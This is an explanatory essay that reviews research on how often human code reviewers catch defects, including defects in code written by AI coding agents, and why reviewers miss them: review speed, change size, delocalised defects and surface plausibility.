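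Rushed reviews can predict defects without causing any. In a hypothetical project, a team makes 1,000 changes to troublesome old files and 1,000 to stable files. However carefully anyone reviews them, 20% of the changes to old files and 5% of the changes to stable files lead to defects. Because the team knows the old files well, it rushes 60% of those reviews but only 20% of the others. The 800 rushed reviews cover 600 changes to old files and 200 to stable ones, and 130 of these changes (16%) lead to defects. Of the 1,200 changes reviewed without rushing, 120 (10%) lead to defects. From these totals alone, rushing would appear to raise the risk by more than half.

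The distortion can also run the other way and hide a real benefit of careful reading. If reviewers slow down for changes that look dangerous, slow reviews will tend to precede more defects. So the Chrome result is a good reason to distrust correlations between review speed and later defects, including those that favour slow reading, but it doesn't show that speed makes no difference. Kemerer and Paulk's result seems the best guide, and it suggests that reviewers miss more defects when they read faster than a couple of hundred lines an hour. How many more they miss in a large, unfamiliar codebase is much less clear.

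### Changes that touch many directories

Line count is a crude measure of how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. A thousand lines in a single new file can be easier to follow than a hundred lines spread across twenty existing files. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

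To find security defects that reviewers had caught, the researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow" and "leak", read the results, and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had raised a real security defect and the change's author had accepted the point. To find defects that reviewers had missed, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker, traced each through the version history to the changes that introduced it, and looked up the 374 reviews that had approved those changes. The 516 and 374 reviews come from separate searches, so their ratio is not a detection rate.

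Of 18 review attributes, the number of directories that a change touched was the best predictor of a missed defect. Each extra directory multiplied the odds of a catch by about 0.76, which would lower an even chance to about 43%. Paul and colleagues had dropped the number of files and the number of changed lines from the model because both were so closely correlated with the number of directories. The result therefore doesn't show whether reviewers miss defects because a change is spread out or just because it is large. Size also seems to matter at Microsoft, where the share of review comments that are useful falls as changes get bigger, though noticeably only from about 20 files.

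The kinds of defect in the two groups suggest why spread might matter:

| Security defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be unsafe | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (the result depends on which of two processes gets there first) | 73 | 10 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
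| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

A reviewer can spot an unsafe function from a single line, but noticing that a program uses memory after releasing it requires finding the release and every path from there to a later use, possibly in different files. The contrast in the table is probably too stark, though, because reviewers object to unsafe functions whether or not an attacker could exploit them, while a missed defect entered the study only if it was serious enough for someone to report. The model also had no variable for the kind of defect, so the number of directories may partly stand in for it. For instance, access-control code might be both hard to check and likely to be spread across many directories.

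Paul and colleagues also found that people who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a security defect, and they advised managers to watch for "review fatigue". But they counted all the reviews a person had ever done in the project, which doesn't measure how busy or tired that person was that week. Prolific reviewers may hurry, as the researchers point out, or may lack the special skills security requires. They may also get the hardest changes. Adding reviewers made no measurable difference. Longer reviews caught more, but the study timed a review from submission to merging or abandonment, so most of that time may have been waiting.

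### The last file in the list

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 138 Java projects on GitHub and found that files near the top of the list get more comments, even after accounting for lines changed and whether the file contains tests. Because alphabetical order isn't random, they also ran an experiment.

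The researchers gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a seeded functional defect, and the participants didn't know there were any defects. One defect was a wrong boundary. According to a comment in the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break" statement in a list of shipping rates, so the program continued from the UK rate into the default rate and charged both. The researchers chose at random which defective file each participant saw first.

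| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the wrong boundary is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for the missing break could easily be, so it is unclear whether position matters for that defect. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the wrong boundary takes more mental effort to find, because the reviewer has to read the comment, work out what the code does and compare the two. A missing break is a familiar pattern, and one participant who found it mentioned looking for it out of habit.

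Overall, about half the participants found each defect, and 30 of the 106 found neither. The whole change was at most 315 lines, well within SmartBear's maximum, so keeping a change small doesn't guarantee that people read the end as carefully as the beginning. The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, and this difference in time could explain the lower detection rate without any fatigue.

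After the task, the researchers showed participants both defects and asked whether the position of the file had affected their chances of finding them. For each defect, about three-quarters said it had not. Most of them may have been right about the missing break, but their answers about the wrong boundary don't fit the results. People may be poor judges of what they have missed, so someone who checks a coding agent's work and feels sure of it may still have overlooked defects.

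Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 changes from 182 projects. They counted a file as buggy if the next change to that file included a bug fix, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmer's description. They found that 56.7% of files at the top of the list were buggy, compared with 61.5% at position 30. The trend is statistically clear, but almost any trend would be with 756,814 files, and this one is tiny. Buggy files had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others.

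The trend is also hard to interpret. The method labels 57% of all files as buggy, so the label probably reflects how often people work on a file as much as what reviewers missed. A file can reach position 30 only in a change with at least 30 files, and such changes differ from small ones in many other ways. The same data show bug rates above 60% for changes with two or three files, 35% for changes with ten, and above 59% for changes with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones too much to read. The deep drop at ten files could also come from a few unusual projects.

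Their figures on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by 8.7%. With ten more files, the odds fall to about 40% of what they were. Reviewers evidently don't write more comments in proportion to the number of files. Some files without comments were no doubt fine, and reviewers may have read others closely and had nothing to add, but a long change with many comments can still contain files that nobody has read carefully.

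### Long watches and rare defects

Reviewers could get worse as a session goes on, even if the size of the change and their reading speed stay constant. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, in experiments prompted by the Royal Air Force's worries about radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened about a dozen times in half an hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. If reviewers' performance followed the same pattern, most of the decline would come before the recommended hour was up.

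A double step on the dial is over in a moment, while a line of code stays on the screen, and a reader can slow down or go back. Tired reviewers may therefore start skimming, in which case their decline would show up as faster reading, and a study of reading speed would already include it. But following a program's logic takes much more effort than watching a pointer, so people might tire of it sooner. A fair test would give people the same code in different orders over several hours and control how long they spend on each part. The file-position experiment varied the order but let participants divide their time as they liked.

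The rarity of defects can also cause reviewers to miss them, even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on images without one.

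Part of the effect is a reasonable response to the odds. Imagine a searcher whose impression of each image is a number x. It averages 0 for images without a target and 3 for images with one, and has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If p is the share of images with a target, the searcher makes the fewest mistakes by reporting one only when

x > 1.5 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 3

The table compares this ideal searcher with the people in the experiment.

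| Images with a target | Ideal searcher's threshold | Ideal searcher's misses | Ideal searcher's false alarms | Misses in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% | 30% |

The ideal searcher sees equally well in every row. It misses a larger share of targets when they are rare only because it needs stronger evidence to conclude that one is likely. Requiring that evidence is right if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. In code review they often don't, since a false alarm may waste ten minutes while a missed security defect may expose every customer's data. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence returns to 1.5. Reviewers who still demand stronger evidence because defects are rare are then making a harmful mistake.

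Psychologists disagree about how robust the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty keypresses. Wolfe's group still found the effect in later experiments with more realistic luggage images, even when people could make corrections.

Its application to code is uncertain for other reasons. A luggage screener looks for a few kinds of object and answers yes or no within seconds, whereas a code reviewer looks for every kind of defect, takes minutes or hours, and usually finds something to comment on, even if it is only a variable's name. Functional defects could be rare even when reviewers often find something to comment on, and nobody knows which of the two frequencies affects their alertness. Still, defects are rarer in most working code than in the experiments, which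 is one more reason to expect lower detection rates in everyday review. If coding agents make fewer mistakes in future, people may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

If faulty changes became rarer, reviewers would miss a larger share of them, but fewer would get through in total. At the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, reviewers checking 1,000 changes would miss 35 faulty ones if half the changes were faulty, 16 if 10% were, and 3 if 1% were.

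### How long the reading would take

Whatever the ideal reading speed is, it sets a minimum on the hours needed to read a codebase. This table uses 400 lines an hour, the lower end of SmartBear's range for top speed, and 200, the pace Kemerer and Paulk examined. The last column assumes one person reads 400 lines an hour for 2.6 hours a week, the median time Google's developers spent on review in the study by Sadowski and colleagues.

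| Lines | Hours at 400 an hour | Hours at 200 an hour | One person at 2.6 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 week |
| 10,000 | 25 | 50 | 10 weeks |
| 500,000 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 9 years |

These times cover a single reading, not the time spent writing comments, checking the author's corrections or reading any code that has changed in the meantime.

Teams had time for this when people wrote all the code. Reading the 3.2 million lines in the Cisco study at 400 lines an hour would take 8,000 hours, or a little under four hours a week for each of 50 developers over ten months. This workload is manageable because the reviewers also wrote the code, so the amount to read could grow only as fast as the team could write. Coding agents remove that limit, so the number and size of changes can grow while the number of readers stays the same.

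To read 500,000 lines in a 40-hour week, a single reviewer would need to read 12,500 lines an hour, or about three and a half lines a second. That is more than twelve times the speed at which SmartBear assumed that people had stopped looking. Fifty reviewers could finish in 25 hours each at 400 lines an hour, but each would read only 2% of the code. If one part of the code releases memory that another part goes on using, different reviewers may well read the two parts, and neither would see the whole defect.

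## Reviewing code one does not know

A reviewer who reads both the line that releases memory and the later line that uses it can still miss the defect, because neither line looks wrong. To recognise a defect, a reviewer has to notice that the code doesn't do what it should, and often the code itself doesn't show what it should do.

A reviewer needs to know what the code is meant to do. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people could find the wrong boundary only because a comment said which customers should get the discount. Sometimes a reviewer also needs to know what the team has already tried and rejected. For example, a change that speeds up a shop's website by keeping recent prices in memory looks like an improvement, unless the reviewer remembers that the team removed the same shortcut two years ago because customers were seeing old prices.

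A reviewer also needs to know the rules that other parts of the program follow. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, gives an example from a library's booking system, written in Java. This loop, simplified and with its parts renamed, should delete every booking whose date has passed:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < bookings.size(); i++) {
    if (today.after(bookings.get(i)))
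        bookings.remove(i);
}
```

The second line appears to remove a booking if today is after the booking's date. But a booking is a record that contains a person and a date, and the line compares today with the whole record. Java's `after` accepts any kind of object and returns "false" for anything that isn't a date, so the loop never deletes a booking and produces no error message. The correct line would get the date out of the booking first. To notice the defect, a reviewer has to know how `after` treats other objects and how the program defines a booking, and neither fact appears near the loop.

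### Delocalised defects

In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (2000), Dunsmore, Roper and Wood called defects like this one delocalised, meaning that a reader has to combine information from several parts of the software to recognise them. They are especially common in object-oriented languages such as Java, where programmers divide a program into many classes, each defining one kind of object and the operations on it. A single action may pass through several classes, usually in different files. Dunsmore warned that tracing every such action could make a 200-line inspection about ten times as long, which at 200 lines an hour would mean about ten hours of reading instead of one.

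In the first of three experiments at the University of Strathclyde, 41 third-year students had up to two hours to read about 200 lines of code. The code extended a library system, and the students had already designed and programmed their own versions of that system. Each copy of the code contained one of two sets of ten defects, most of them inserted deliberately. Averaged across the individual defects in Dunsmore's results, the detection rate was 76% for defects that students could recognise from the code in front of them and 51% for those that required information from elsewhere.

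At least 74% of students found each of three defects that required outside information, but no more than half found any one of the others. Two of the three conflicted with a diagram the students had and with what they knew about libraries, and students could guess the third from reasonable assumptions about the method it was in. Nine of the 18 students who read the booking loop noticed its fault. Such a loop can also skip an item after deleting one, because the next item moves into the deleted item's place. None of the 41 students found a defect of this kind.

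Professionals seem to have similar trouble. Twelve of the 13 who answered Dunsmore's survey said that problem defects involved information spread over several classes. Many of the security defects that reviewers missed in Chromium OS fit the same pattern.

### Reading techniques

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood then tried to teach people to find delocalised defects. In their "systematic" technique, a reviewer starts with the classes that depend least on others and writes a short summary of what each method (a named block of code within a class) does, looking up everything the method refers to. Later readers can use the summary instead of the method. The second experiment compared this technique with unaided reading on two extensions to a hotel booking system. The third used an airline booking system to compare it with a checklist of questions about common faults and with "use-case" reading, in which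 the reviewer follows a task, such as cancelling a seat, through the program.

| Code | Technique | Defects present | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel gym | Unaided | 13 | 3.4 (26%) |
| Hotel gym | Systematic | 13 | 3.9 (30%) |
| Hotel conference rooms | Unaided | 10 | 3.0 (30%) |
| Hotel conference rooms | Systematic | 10 | 3.4 (34%) |
| Airline | Checklist | 14 | 7.3 (52%) |
| Airline | Systematic | 14 | 6.2 (44%) |
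| Airline | Use-case | 14 | 5.7 (41%) |

The small gains on the hotel code could easily be due to chance. All 53 students read unaided first, so practice could explain them too. The technique made more difference to which defects people found. Three of the delocalised defects were found only by systematic readers, 12% to 32% of whom found each one. But 75% of unaided readers noticed a call that passed its values in the wrong order, compared with 32% of systematic readers. The systematic readers had already summarised the method being called, and many apparently didn't look back at it.

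Most of the readers who were weakest unaided improved with the systematic technique, while the strongest did no better or got worse. Dunsmore suggests that the technique may help weak readers and constrain strong ones. However, if luck partly determined who did best and worst the first time, the two groups' results would have moved closer together anyway.

The checklist did best on the airline code, though the evidence for a real difference among the three techniques is weak (p = 0.09). The researchers had written its questions using defects from their earlier experiments, and 11 of the 14 airline defects were similar to those. A reviewer looking for unfamiliar kinds of defects wouldn't have that advantage. Systematic readers did well on delocalised defects and worse on simple ones, so Dunsmore recommends teams whose members use different techniques. The experiment had no unaided group, so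 it can't show whether any of the three techniques is better than simply reading the code.

### Does knowing the files help?

If reviewers miss defects because they lack context, people who already know the files should find more. In the largest study of this, researchers used an automatic classifier to sort about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects into useful and not useful. When people had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of their comments on it were useful, compared with 32% to 37% for people reviewing it for the first time. The share rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off at 70% to 80%. Having edited a file made less difference, from one percentage point in one project to 11 in another.

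But newcomers to a file might find as many defects as anyone else and still have a lower share of useful comments. They ask questions to understand the file, and the Microsoft developers whose opinions shaped the classifier generally didn't consider such questions useful.

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, labelled 2,500 comments from an open-source project by hand. They found no statistically significant link between a comment's usefulness and how often the reviewer had reviewed the file or how much of it they had written. Their statistical model explained very little of the variation in usefulness, so it could have missed a real benefit from knowing the file. Reviewers who had written more of a file did make fewer discussion comments, a category that includes questions, relative to comments about functional defects. This is consistent with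 questions accounting for part of the Microsoft gap.

Paul and colleagues' study of caught and missed security defects in Chromium OS comes closer to measuring detection. A one-unit increase in its measure of a reviewer's past reviews of the same file multiplied the odds of catching a defect by 1.83, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. File ownership had no statistically significant effect, although the estimate was positive. Having reviewed a file before probably helps people find defects in it, but the evidence that having written part of it helps is weaker.

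### When nobody wrote the code

A reviewer who doesn't know the code can ask the person who wrote it, who usually had to understand the change in order to make it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes this as a check built into programming, because people who don't understand a codebase don't get far in changing it. Coding agents remove the check. Someone can use one to submit a change that passes its tests without understanding it, and may even believe they do understand it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis expects the same to be true of code.

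The check was never perfect, since people have always copied code they didn't understand. When an agent writes the code, the person who requested it still knows part of the intent. Someone who asks an agent to delete expired bookings, for example, can say whether today's bookings count as expired. But they may not know why the agent deletes the records rather than marking them as expired, or whether another part of the program still needs them.

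For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory from them largely by hand. In these sources, practitioners complain that they have to reconstruct the intent of agent-written code before they can check it. According to the theory, this makes review slower and less motivating, and less effective even when the reviewer makes a full effort. Agarwal and colleagues say the theory still needs testing. Their sources over-represent early adopters and people selling tools, and language models may have written some of the posts.

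Reviewers who reconstruct a program's purpose from its code are likely to miss defects. If the code is the only evidence of what it should do, a discount for levels 3 and 4 will appear intended even if the boundary is wrong, and the reviewer cannot recognise the error however carefully they read.

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. On another question, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest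 of the system.

These figures measure confidence, and the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment overestimated how many faults they had found. The 26% also leaves out anyone who was only fairly confident. Still, a reviewer who understands the intent but not every detail could easily approve the booking loop, because its intent is obvious and the fault is in a detail.

Experiments on AI-written code don't always include this difficulty. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how people review code labelled as AI-generated, used files that averaged 77 lines and avoided dependencies between them. That makes it easier to isolate the effect of the label, but it leaves out delocalised defects.

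### Can the agent explain its own code?

An agent can answer questions about its code at any time, search the whole codebase for the rules that a line depends on, and document its reasons as it works. Human authors, by contrast, often leave the company, forget why they made a change, or describe it only as "bug fix". If a team keeps the full record of an agent's work, that record may also show which approaches the agent tried and dropped.

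It is less clear that such explanations help people find defects. The nearest thing to a test may be Dunsmore's hotel experiment, where the systematic readers had ready-made summaries of the program's other classes as well as summaries they wrote themselves. They found three delocalised defects that no unaided reader found, but their overall detection rate hardly improved. Even among the students who opened the documentation relevant to a defect, usually no more than a quarter found the defect.

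Turzo and Bosu's data offer weak evidence that clear descriptions help. When the description of a change was easier to read, comments were slightly more likely to concern functional defects rather than documentation. Its length made no difference. But they tested 60 relationships of this kind, and about three would look statistically significant by chance even if none were real. Reviewers also tend to prefer well-explained patches, though that doesn't mean they find more of the defects in them.

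In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 16 developers make three changes to a project with a coding agent. Half used only a chat window, and half also had a live map that a language model generated, showing the project's parts and the connections between them. The groups scored similarly on the main test of how well they understood the project. Developers with the map showed more understanding of how the parts were related, which people need in order to find delocalised defects, but they found the work more mentally demanding. Both groups could ask the agent for explanations, so the experiment can't show what explanations add, and it didn't measure how many defects people found.

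Explanations can also come from an AI reviewer. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. When they correctly rejected a program, the explanation nearly always identified the planted defect, according to the models that judged it. This could save a developer a lot of searching. But the reviewers that had to explain and fix rejected 16% of the correct programs in an audited set. In those cases, the developer has to work out that the reported fault doesn't exist.

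An agent that gets `after` wrong when it writes the booking loop may well make the same mistake when it explains the loop, and say that the loop deletes expired bookings. A reviewer who accepts this explanation has less reason to look up `after`. Spinellis warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated advice and check less themselves. But a reviewer who tests the explanation, by adding an expired booking and running the loop, could find the defect.

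Explanations are also less helpful when they leave out the reasons for a change. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding that agents describe what they changed better than why they changed it. If nobody recorded the reasons at the time, an agent asked for them later has to infer them from the code, as a human reviewer would.

### Losing track of a whole codebase

Programmers used to learn a codebase largely by writing and changing it. The computer scientist Peter Naur called the understanding they built up this way, of how the program works and why, a theory of the program. When agents write the code, people have to get this understanding from reading it. If they don't read much of it either, the team gradually loses the understanding it needs to explain, judge and maintain the program, a loss that Chou and colleagues call cognitive debt.

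A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Say that a team starts out knowing its entire codebase, agents replace a random 20% of the code each year, and someone on the team gets to know 30% of the new code by reading it closely. After t years, the share of the code that someone knows is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8^t

This comes to 86% after one year and 53% after five. If agents replace 40% of the code each year, the 0.8 becomes 0.6, and the share after five years is only 35%. The team's knowledge then falls faster, but in both cases it falls towards 30%, the share of new code that people get to know. The effect on delocalised defects is larger. If the team knows a random 53% of the code, it has only about a 28% chance of knowing both of two related parts.

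The model leaves out people who leave or forget, and it holds the 30% constant. Agarwal and colleagues propose that it would fall. In their theory, people review changes less thoroughly when they don't understand the surrounding code, so they learn less from each review and are worse prepared for the next.

The Microsoft figures are more encouraging, because reviewers' comments became most useful after about five reviews of the same file. A team might therefore preserve its knowledge of important files by sending changes to the same few people, provided they read the changes closely. Replacing 20% of a 500,000-line codebase each year means 100,000 new lines. Reading them all at 200 lines an hour would take 500 hours, or about ten hours a week for one person. If agents wrote ten times as much, it would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs.

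## Defects in machine-written code and how often people notice them

Having to read so much code would matter less if agents wrote few defects, or if the defects were easy to see. The number of defects and their visibility need to be measured separately. Suppose a person makes 10 mistakes and reviewers find 70% of them, while a model doing the same work makes 5 and reviewers find 20%. Then 3 of the person's mistakes reach users and 4 of the model's do, even though the model made half as many.

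### How many defects there are

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 Python and Java functions that people published on GitHub with versions that three models wrote from each function's description. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo from April 2023 (the ChatGPT of the time), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, all now obsolete. Static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, checked both the human and the model versions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

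| Author | Python, any defect | Java, any defect | Python, security | Java, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

For defects in general, neither people's code nor models' code is clearly better, and the totals combine very different kinds of findings. Nearly half of the findings in people's Python code were violations of a single rule, which forbids using parts of a class that its author marked as internal. Programmers often break this rule on purpose. The most common fault in the models' Python code was a function input that is never used, which may be harmless or may mean the function ignores something it needs.

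The security findings are more consistent, with all three models doing worse than people in both languages. ChatGPT's Python code had 13,419 places where an attacker might inject an operating-system command, compared with 2,243 in people's code. The models' Python functions averaged 4 to 7 lines, compared with 13 for people's, so the gap in security findings is wider when measured per line. People's code had about 7 findings per thousand lines, while the models' code had between 20 and 27.

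Static analysers can't check whether a function does what its description asks, so they would probably miss the defect in the list function that sorts its result and then loses the order. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they were given only a description, while the human authors knew the rest of the project.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the work to C, where human-written code had 13,565 high-severity security findings and the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491. The findings in the human code were mostly places where a program could write past the end of its allotted memory. The models' functions were again about half as long, so most of their advantage disappears per line. The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Its code had defects on about two-thirds of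 them and security findings on about a third. These aren't rates for ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks for which earlier code had many problems.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written without it. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request with AI and 6.45 without, a widely quoted result. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common. CodeRabbit had a commercial interest in the result, and it counted the issues its own tool reported, some of which may be false alarms. The averages are per pull request, so larger changes in the AI group could account for some of the difference. The company also assumed that any pull request without signs of AI help was human work. If some of those 150 had AI help, the real gap could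 be wider.

Evidence from code that projects have accepted is more favourable to the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared merged pull requests from five agents with those from people, using data collected in 2025. The study identified later bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "crash" in their descriptions, then traced the corrected lines back to the change that had introduced them. In each of four periods, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and tiny even then. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, similarly found that agents' commits came just before a bug fix to the same file less often than chance would predict.

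*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents and people add about the same number of suspicious security patterns per line. Claude Code stood out, with at least one such pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, roughly twice the human rate. This may be because its pull requests are larger, since the study of merged pull requests found that Claude changed more lines in each one than people did.

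Several things could explain why agents look better here than in CodeRabbit's count. Maintainers had already rejected the pull requests they thought were bad. People also tend to give agents easier work, and the most common tasks in the merged pull requests were documentation, dependency updates and tests. Finally, tracing bug fixes counts only the defects that somebody noticed, so if agents' mistakes are harder to notice than people's, this method makes agents look more reliable than they are.

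Two findings cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) are consistent with that possibility but don't prove it. Later programmers changed agents' code less often than people's, but their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. Of the problems that static analysers had found in agents' changes, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

### Surface plausibility

In human-written code, inconsistent names, a block of disabled code or a tangled condition may show reviewers where the author was rushed or confused, so they can slow down there. Code has surface plausibility when it looks clean, idiomatic and finished, whether or not it is correct. The faulty list function has surface plausibility because it is short and sensibly named, and its last line looks like a precaution against duplicates.

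Improta and colleagues' data provide a rough test of whether tidiness is related to defects in the same way in machine-written code as in human code. They measured each function's predictability by how well a statistical model trained on the same author's code could guess each symbol from the few before it. After they accounted for length, people's less predictable code had slightly more defects, with correlations between unpredictability and defects of 0.05 or 0.06 in all three languages. Code from OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. In Python, however, the correlation was −0.18 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.14 for Qwen2.5-Coder, so their more predictable code tended to have more defects. These models tended to repeat the same faults in boilerplate, such as nearly empty classes.

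A reviewer who slowed down only for irregular code would therefore look in the wrong places in those two models' Python. But all of these correlations are weak. Even in human code, irregularity was a poor guide to the kinds of defects that static analysers find, so losing that guide may hurt reviewers less than one would expect.

Missing code is probably a bigger problem. CodeRabbit found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in the AI-written pull requests as in the human-written ones, and a missing check leaves no untidy line for a reviewer to notice. In the GitHub comparison, the models' functions also had about half as many branches as people's. Some of the missing branches were surely unnecessary, but others would have handled unusual inputs.

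CodeRabbit says machine-written code often seems consistent but departs from the project's own naming and structure, which someone who knows the project would notice but a newcomer might not. Reviewers may also judge the same oddity differently depending on who they think wrote it. A game developer in the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code had a reason for it, but found the same complexity suspicious in code from an AI.

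Agents also remove many visible defects before anyone else sees the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) traces how Claude wrote an entire codebase. In 15 of the 105 steps in which Claude generated code, it introduced errors that it corrected before committing. Four of these errors were in the program, eight were in the tests, and in the other three cases Claude had failed to update the tests after a correct change. An agent that runs tests and repairs whatever fails will leave mostly defects that the tests can't detect. People who test their own work do the same, but an agent can repeat the cycle many times in an hour.

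### What people did with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice defects in finished code from an agent. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python, and seven considered themselves advanced. Each used a coding agent to write six functions for what looked like a gym's software. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

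Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They still found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. (One task had no usable result.) The rate varied widely by defect.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
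| List who attended each class | Drops people from every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Order a waiting list by joining time | Keeps a person's first listed request, even if another is earlier | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again in the final sort | 6 of 12 (50%) |
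| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It might have been 75% with six defects like the ignored refunds, or 8% with six like the back-to-back classes. The back-to-back defect is a single wrong comparison sign, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It closely resembles the wrong discount boundary in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. More people found that defect, but they were reading human-written code and most were developers.

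Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of each session to work out where the 43 unsuccessful attempts went wrong.

| Where the attempt failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did more, but nothing specific, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
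| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect, although most of them weren't idle. To expose the ignored refunds, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and check whether the total was zero. Running the supplied example repeatedly or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't have helped. When participants did produce evidence of a defect, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases, a higher share than among Basili and Selby's testers.

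After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. About nine in ten participants did some extra checking in both rounds, but in the second round they aimed more of it at specific requirements. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may also have helped. Since reviewers at work seldom get such a warning, the first-round rate of 28% may better reflect ordinary behaviour.

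More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the advanced group handled only about 14 tasks with such defects in total. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Confidence when the code is wrong

Participants were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results after the first round barely changed this. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. A team might learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how sure they are.

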